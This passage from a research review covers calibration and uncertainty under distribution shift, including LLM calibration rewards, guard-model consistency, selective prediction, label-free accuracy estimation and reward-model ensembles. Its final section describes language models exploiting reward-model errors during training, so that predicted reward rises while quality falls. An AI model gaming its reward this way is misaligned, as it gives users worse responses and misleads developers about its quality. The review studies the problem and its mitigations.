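They also explain why calibration rewards often fall short. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model states, so a model that almost never says 30% has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on its own answers, relabelled with a wide range of confidence levels. Adding this stage lowered ECE to 17–19 points for all five rewards and raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average. But the stage also trains the model on its own correct solutions,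 which may explain the extra accuracy. With no reinforcement learning afterwards, the stage gave 46.4% accuracy, the highest in the comparison, with an ECE of 25.5 points.

### Preserving early uncertainty

For multiple-choice questions, a language model can give each option a probability, as a classifier does. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, noticed that calibration is often best early in fine-tuning. Further training improves accuracy slightly but makes the model much more overconfident.

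The EUA-Cal method saves an early version of the model and penalises the final version for departing from the early one's probabilities. For example, it discourages the final version from giving an answer 99% if the early version gave it 70%. A second penalty uses the early version's internal features, on the grounds that the model should be less confident about questions whose features are far from those typical of any answer class.

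Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other sets.

| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, EUA-Cal | ECE, ordinary | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.8 | 77.6 | 18.3 | 9.3 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 92.4 | 92.2 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.1 | 73.1 | 25.4 | 12.5 |

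ECE fell by about half or more on every set. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points on ARC-Challenge, well beyond the variation between runs, while the changes on the other two sets are small enough to be chance. As with Bayesian fine-tuning of DistilBERT, better calibration did not reliably come with better accuracy.

### Can robustness improve calibration?

Robustness might also aid calibration. Guard models are language models that check whether a chatbot's answers are safe, and their scores can depend on wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 98% safe but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as 41% safe.

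They trained six guard models to give paraphrases of an answer the same score. The training used no safety labels and did not aim to improve calibration. The next table shows accuracy and ECE on BeaverTails, a separate dataset with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 68.7 | 72.0 | 28.3 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 72.5 | 74.5 | 25.6 | 18.3 |
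| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.0 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 42.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.7 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

Pinneri and Louizos report that expected calibration error (ECE) fell by up to 40%, although the largest reduction in these figures is 35%. Calibration got worse for the two Granite models, which were well calibrated to begin with, though the larger one became more accurate.

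Consistency alone probably didn't cause the improvements. The training needs a common target score for each set of paraphrases, and the obvious choice is the mean of their scores. With that target, the models often changed their verdicts least between paraphrases, but average ECE stayed at 27.3 points. It fell to 24.2 only with a more cautious rule. If four paraphrases score 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean is 0.475, but the cautious rule treats the 0.9 as an outlier and sets the target at 0.3. A guard that calls answers safe too often may become more accurate and better calibrated just because its scores fall. So these results are only weak evidence that robustness itself improves calibration.

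Pinneri and Louizos also suggest that calibration improves consistency, because temperature scaling reduced the rate of changed verdicts among answers with middling scores, from 50% to 3% for ShieldGemma. But temperature scaling left every verdict the same, as they acknowledge, and only changed which answers counted as middling.

### What counts as unfamiliar?

Developers of a tissue classifier know which hospitals supplied its training images, but the text used to train a large language model is often partly unknown, so nobody can be sure that a test is unlike all of it. In the experiments above, "out-of-distribution" means only that the test questions differ from those used in the last stage of training.

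TriviaQA dates from 2017 and GPQA from 2023, so the models may have seen some of the questions, or pages that answer them, during pretraining. This weakens both datasets as tests of performance on unfamiliar tasks, because high accuracy may reflect memory and good calibration earlier experience with the same topics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when its goals or the form of interaction change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that performance can drop abruptly under severe shifts, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

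Training a small model from scratch is one way to be sure that the test data are unfamiliar to it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains one on simple generated stories that should contain no typos, then adds typos to the test stories. The shift is real, but a toy model's response to typos is weak evidence of how a large model handles a new task.

### Strong models on new questions

Unpublished questions avoid part of this problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models and scored their stated confidence by squared error, where lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.188, and five of the models did worse.

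Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Although the questions were new, many involved arithmetic or recalling words from well-known books, so they were not necessarily new kinds of task.

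Open research problems are less likely to be familiar to a model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its estimate for each. After they removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained.

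| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine of the problems, while its confidence estimates implied it would solve about 54. Its expected calibration error was 51 percentage points. Some of this gap may come from how the list was made, because a model that picks problems by its own confidence will tend to pick those where that confidence is too high.

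Neither study tested whether a calibration reward would have helped these models. The probability estimates for the conjectures were far too high, but they were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and only five of the other 70. Mathematicians with limited computing time would therefore have benefited from starting with the problems it rated highest.

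## How can a system use its uncertainty to fail less under shift?

A hospital can use its model's uncertainty to send doubtful cases to a pathologist, stop using the model if too many answers look doubtful, or choose a treatment that is safe under several possible diagnoses.

### Which cases to refer

Suppose a tumour model answers 1,000 cases at a new hospital and gets 700 right. The hospital refers the 300 cases where the model is least confident to a pathologist, and the model was wrong on 200 of them. The model keeps the other 700 cases and is wrong on 100, so its accuracy on those is 600 / 700 = 86%. Withholding the least confident answers is called selective prediction, and the share of cases the model keeps, here 70%, is its coverage.

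Now suppose a second model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated at the new hospital, but its confidence doesn't help the hospital choose which cases to refer. If the hospital refers 300 cases at random, they will contain about 90 errors, and accuracy on the rest stays at 70%. If the pathologist is right 95% of the time, the hospital makes 115 errors in total with the first model and 225 with the second.

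Selective prediction therefore depends on ranking, or whether wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. Calibration matters for deciding how many cases to refer. If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the hospital should refer every case with more than a 10% chance of error. When confidence is calibrated, those are the cases with confidence below 90%. But if answers with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time at the new hospital, accepting one is, on average, three times as bad as referring it.

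*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with an ideal one that ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. If accuracy on all cases is a and coverage is c, the ideal model's accuracy on the cases it keeps is 100% when c is at most a, and a / c otherwise. The first tumour model is 14 points short of this ideal at 70% coverage.

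Recalibration can't reduce this shortfall if it keeps the answers in the same order. With two labels, a single temperature always does. With three or more labels, it can change the order slightly:

| Scores for three labels | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Case B: 8, 7, 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Scaling changes case B from the less certain of the two to the more certain. In practice, such swaps make little difference. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos with 100 labels, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging five networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging reorders the answers. Every method they tested under shift ranked answers less well as the photos became more corrupted, and also did so on tumour patches from an unseen hospital.

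By contrast, a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues, cited by Rabanser and Papernot, links strong multicalibration to a model's ability to predict its own errors. If a second model predicts the first model's errors better than the first model's confidence does, the first model is not multicalibrated. The constant confidence of 0.7 would fail this test if any feature of the images showed which cases were harder.

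### A temperature for every pixel

Better calibration can improve ranking if the correction differs between inputs. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* tests this on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The networks trained on photos of European cities in good weather (Cityscapes). The shifted test photos showed Indian roads (IDD) or fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC). For one network, Segmenter, ECE was 0.8 points on Cityscapes, 4.1 on IDD and 18.6 on ACDC.

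The most successful correction was local temperature scaling, in which a small second network sets a temperature for each pixel from the image and the first network's scores. Suppose there are two labels, and their scores differ by 2 at both a clear pixel and a foggy pixel, so the confidence at each is 88%. If the second network sets the temperature to 1 for the clear pixel and 4 for the foggy one, the foggy pixel's confidence falls to 62%, and it ranks below the clear pixel.

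The study measures error detection with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 for random rejection and 100% for an ideal ranking. In the tumour example, referring 300 cases raises accuracy by 16 of a possible 30 points, or 52% of the ideal gain. PRR uses the same kind of comparison across every possible number of rejected cases.

Local temperature scaling, trained only on Cityscapes photos, sharply raised PRR in the bad conditions, where it also improved calibration most. It brought no significant gain on the other two datasets, and a single temperature didn't help on any of them.

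A second result suggests that the order of the confidences mattered more than their accuracy. Another method sorts the calibration photos into clusters, fits a temperature to each cluster, and gives a new photo the temperature of the nearest one. This hardly improved calibration on unfamiliar photos, but it made them easier to tell apart from familiar ones because they tended to land in clusters with high temperatures. An operator who only wants a warning that conditions have changed could use this signal even though the probabilities are wrong.

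Networks that labelled familiar scenes more accurately were generally worse at flagging unfamiliar photos, and a small ResNet-18 flagged them best.

A model's confidence can also drop too little when evidence is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tests Google's Gemini on questions about videos. Cutting the number of frames to a third changed its confidence only modestly, although abstaining on its least confident answers still reduced errors. A system with a fixed confidence threshold would therefore still answer nearly as many questions with a third of the frames.

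### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Improved overall accuracy can hide harm to some patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested selective prediction on five datasets with known spurious correlations. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

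Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the worst group's accuracy rose less or fell. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, answering only the more confident half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On CelebA, the hair-colour task, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

Accuracy can fall because abstention removes the answers the model is unsure of and keeps the confident ones, both right and wrong. If the model is right about 40 of the 100 patients in a group, and half of its 50 least confident answers are right, removing those 50 leaves 15 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so accuracy drops from 40% to 30%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, abstaining more often steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts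 above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below.

This is a particular danger under shift, because a group that is rare in the training data may be common at the next hospital. A referral rule that worked well at the old hospital could then make the answers doctors accept less accurate than the model's answers overall.

Group DRO, which trains for the worst group, largely solved the problem in these experiments. It made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and abstention then helped the worst group too. Here a more robust model made the uncertainty more useful, whereas the usual argument is that uncertainty improves robustness.

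### Estimating accuracy without labels

Sometimes a system should stop using the model altogether. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews the theory and describes abstention as a way around the proofs that no method can succeed under arbitrary shift. A model that can decline cases doesn't have to be right about every case. Some of this work lets a model decline single cases, and some lets it reject an entire new dataset.

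To make the second decision, a hospital needs to know how accurate the model is on its own patients, but it may have no labels for them. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, which equals its accuracy if the model is calibrated on the new data but is usually too high under shift.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC). It picks a threshold t on labelled data from the old hospital such that

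share of old cases with confidence below t = error rate on old cases

and then estimates

error rate on new cases = share of new cases with confidence below t

Suppose the model was wrong on 100 of 1,000 old patches, and exactly 100 of its answers had confidence below 0.75. If 280 of 1,000 new patches fall below 0.75, the estimated accuracy on them is 72%. The estimate is correct as long as the number of answers below the threshold matches the number of errors, even if they aren't the same answers. The confidences don't have to be calibrated either. With two labels, temperature scaling moves the threshold and the confidences together, so the estimate stays the same.

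A third estimate uses two networks that differ only in their random seeds. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that the share of unlabelled test images on which two such networks disagree is close to their error rate. This is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of them.

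Garg and colleagues compared the three. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The "calibrated" results use a temperature fitted on familiar data. The ATC column uses the calibrated probabilities of all the labels, not just the top one.

| Shift | Average confidence, uncalibrated | Average confidence, calibrated | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
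| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| FMoW satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar subtypes | 18.3 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 35.7 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Calibrating on familiar data made average confidence a much better estimate of accuracy everywhere, which is a benefit even though calibration corrects no answers. ATC gave better estimates, but it was off by 11 points on new subtypes of animal. If true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from labelling 100 randomly chosen cases would be off by just under 4 points on average, so a hospital that can afford a few labels should probably get them.

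No method can be reliable for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the shift, estimating a classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier. For example, no method can use unlabelled patients to distinguish the two hospitals with reversed disease rates, because the patients look the same at both.

### Why disagreement depends on calibration

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the average disagreement between two networks equals their average error under a calibration condition. The votes of a very large number of trained networks, treated as probabilities, must be calibrated on the new data, taking all the labels together.

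Suppose that, for each patch in some group, 80% of the networks predict tumour and 20% predict healthy. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the votes are calibrated, 80% of these patches do contain tumour, and a random network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. If only 60% of the patches contain tumour at a new hospital, the error rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, while disagreement stays at 0.32.

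On PACS, disagreement between pretrained networks roughly matched error for nine of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photos and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photos.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the votes are calibrated on new data requires labels, and developers who have labels could measure the error directly. The votes are also least likely to be calibrated when it matters. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photos of the same kinds of object. Calibration was worse on the shifted data, and on both datasets it deteriorated as they included images on which the networks disagreed more.

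In their experiments, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, though the theory doesn't explain why. A hospital could therefore reasonably treat a jump in disagreement as an alarm, but it shouldn't take low disagreement as proof of accuracy, since networks that have all learned the same spurious feature will give the same wrong answers.

### When uncertainty changes the best action

In ordinary classification, where a system gets one attempt per case and all errors are equally bad, the best answer is the most probable label, however uncertain it is. Uncertainty can change the best action when a system acts several times or can choose a safer route.

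In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. After enough practice, the robot reads all the training zoos' maps perfectly, so reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on maps. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek in new zoos, even though peeking is never the best strategy for a robot that can read the map.

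The training data are consistent with many possible environments, so they don't determine which one the robot is in. Ghosh and colleagues treat each test episode as if its environment were drawn at random from the posterior and hidden from the robot. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process). If the prior is right, a strategy's average reward in this problem equals its expected reward at test time. The best strategy may depend on what has happened so far, because each result gives evidence about which environment the robot is in.

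Their second example is a guessing game. The system sees an image and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Standard training produced a system that kept repeating the same wrong guess, because its first guess was always right on the training images. Suppose the true probabilities of three labels are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A system that tries them in that order loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points on average. A system that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, and loses about 1.7 points on average. A system that always guesses the first label never finishes in 40% of cases.

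Trying labels in order requires only an uncertainty estimate that ranks them correctly, but choosing between the map and the windows requires a correct probability. A robot that is 99% confident in its map-reading when it should be 80% confident will choose the map.

The LEEP algorithm approximates the ideal strategy with four policies, each trained on a different random sample of the training levels. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy, which gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy picks each direction half the time, so it is less likely to get stuck at a wall.

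Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO ended up performing worse than the random policy it started from, while LEEP did not get worse. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

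The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so these results are more about learning from too few examples than about a change of domain. Ghosh and colleagues describe four policies as a crude approximation to the posterior and did not test whether the approximation's probabilities were calibrated.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

Caution also matters when training causes the shift. Developers often train language models to score well on a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer. As training continues, the language model's responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from. At some point the predicted reward keeps rising while response quality falls, because the language model is exploiting the reward model's errors.

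*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trains five reward models and combines their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. The table shows how this would work for three made-up responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − λ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
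| B, fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| C, fools all five | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |

Between A and B, the mean picks the bad response and the two cautious rules pick the good one. All three rules prefer C.

Coste and colleagues measured true quality with a much larger reward model, which was cheaper than using human judges. In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 30%, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Quality never started to fall as the number of responses grew under the cautious rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

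In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced exploitation, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model eliminated it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and quality dropped noticeably.

These experiments may overstate how well ensembles work, because a reward model stood in for human judges, and any mistake it shared with the five models would not have been counted. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of exploitation that ensembles failed to prevent because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but did not eliminate the problem.

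*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, and the language model approaches the optimal model for the members' mean reward. If the members share a bias, that mean is biased too, so adding more members of the same kind would not stop response C from winning.
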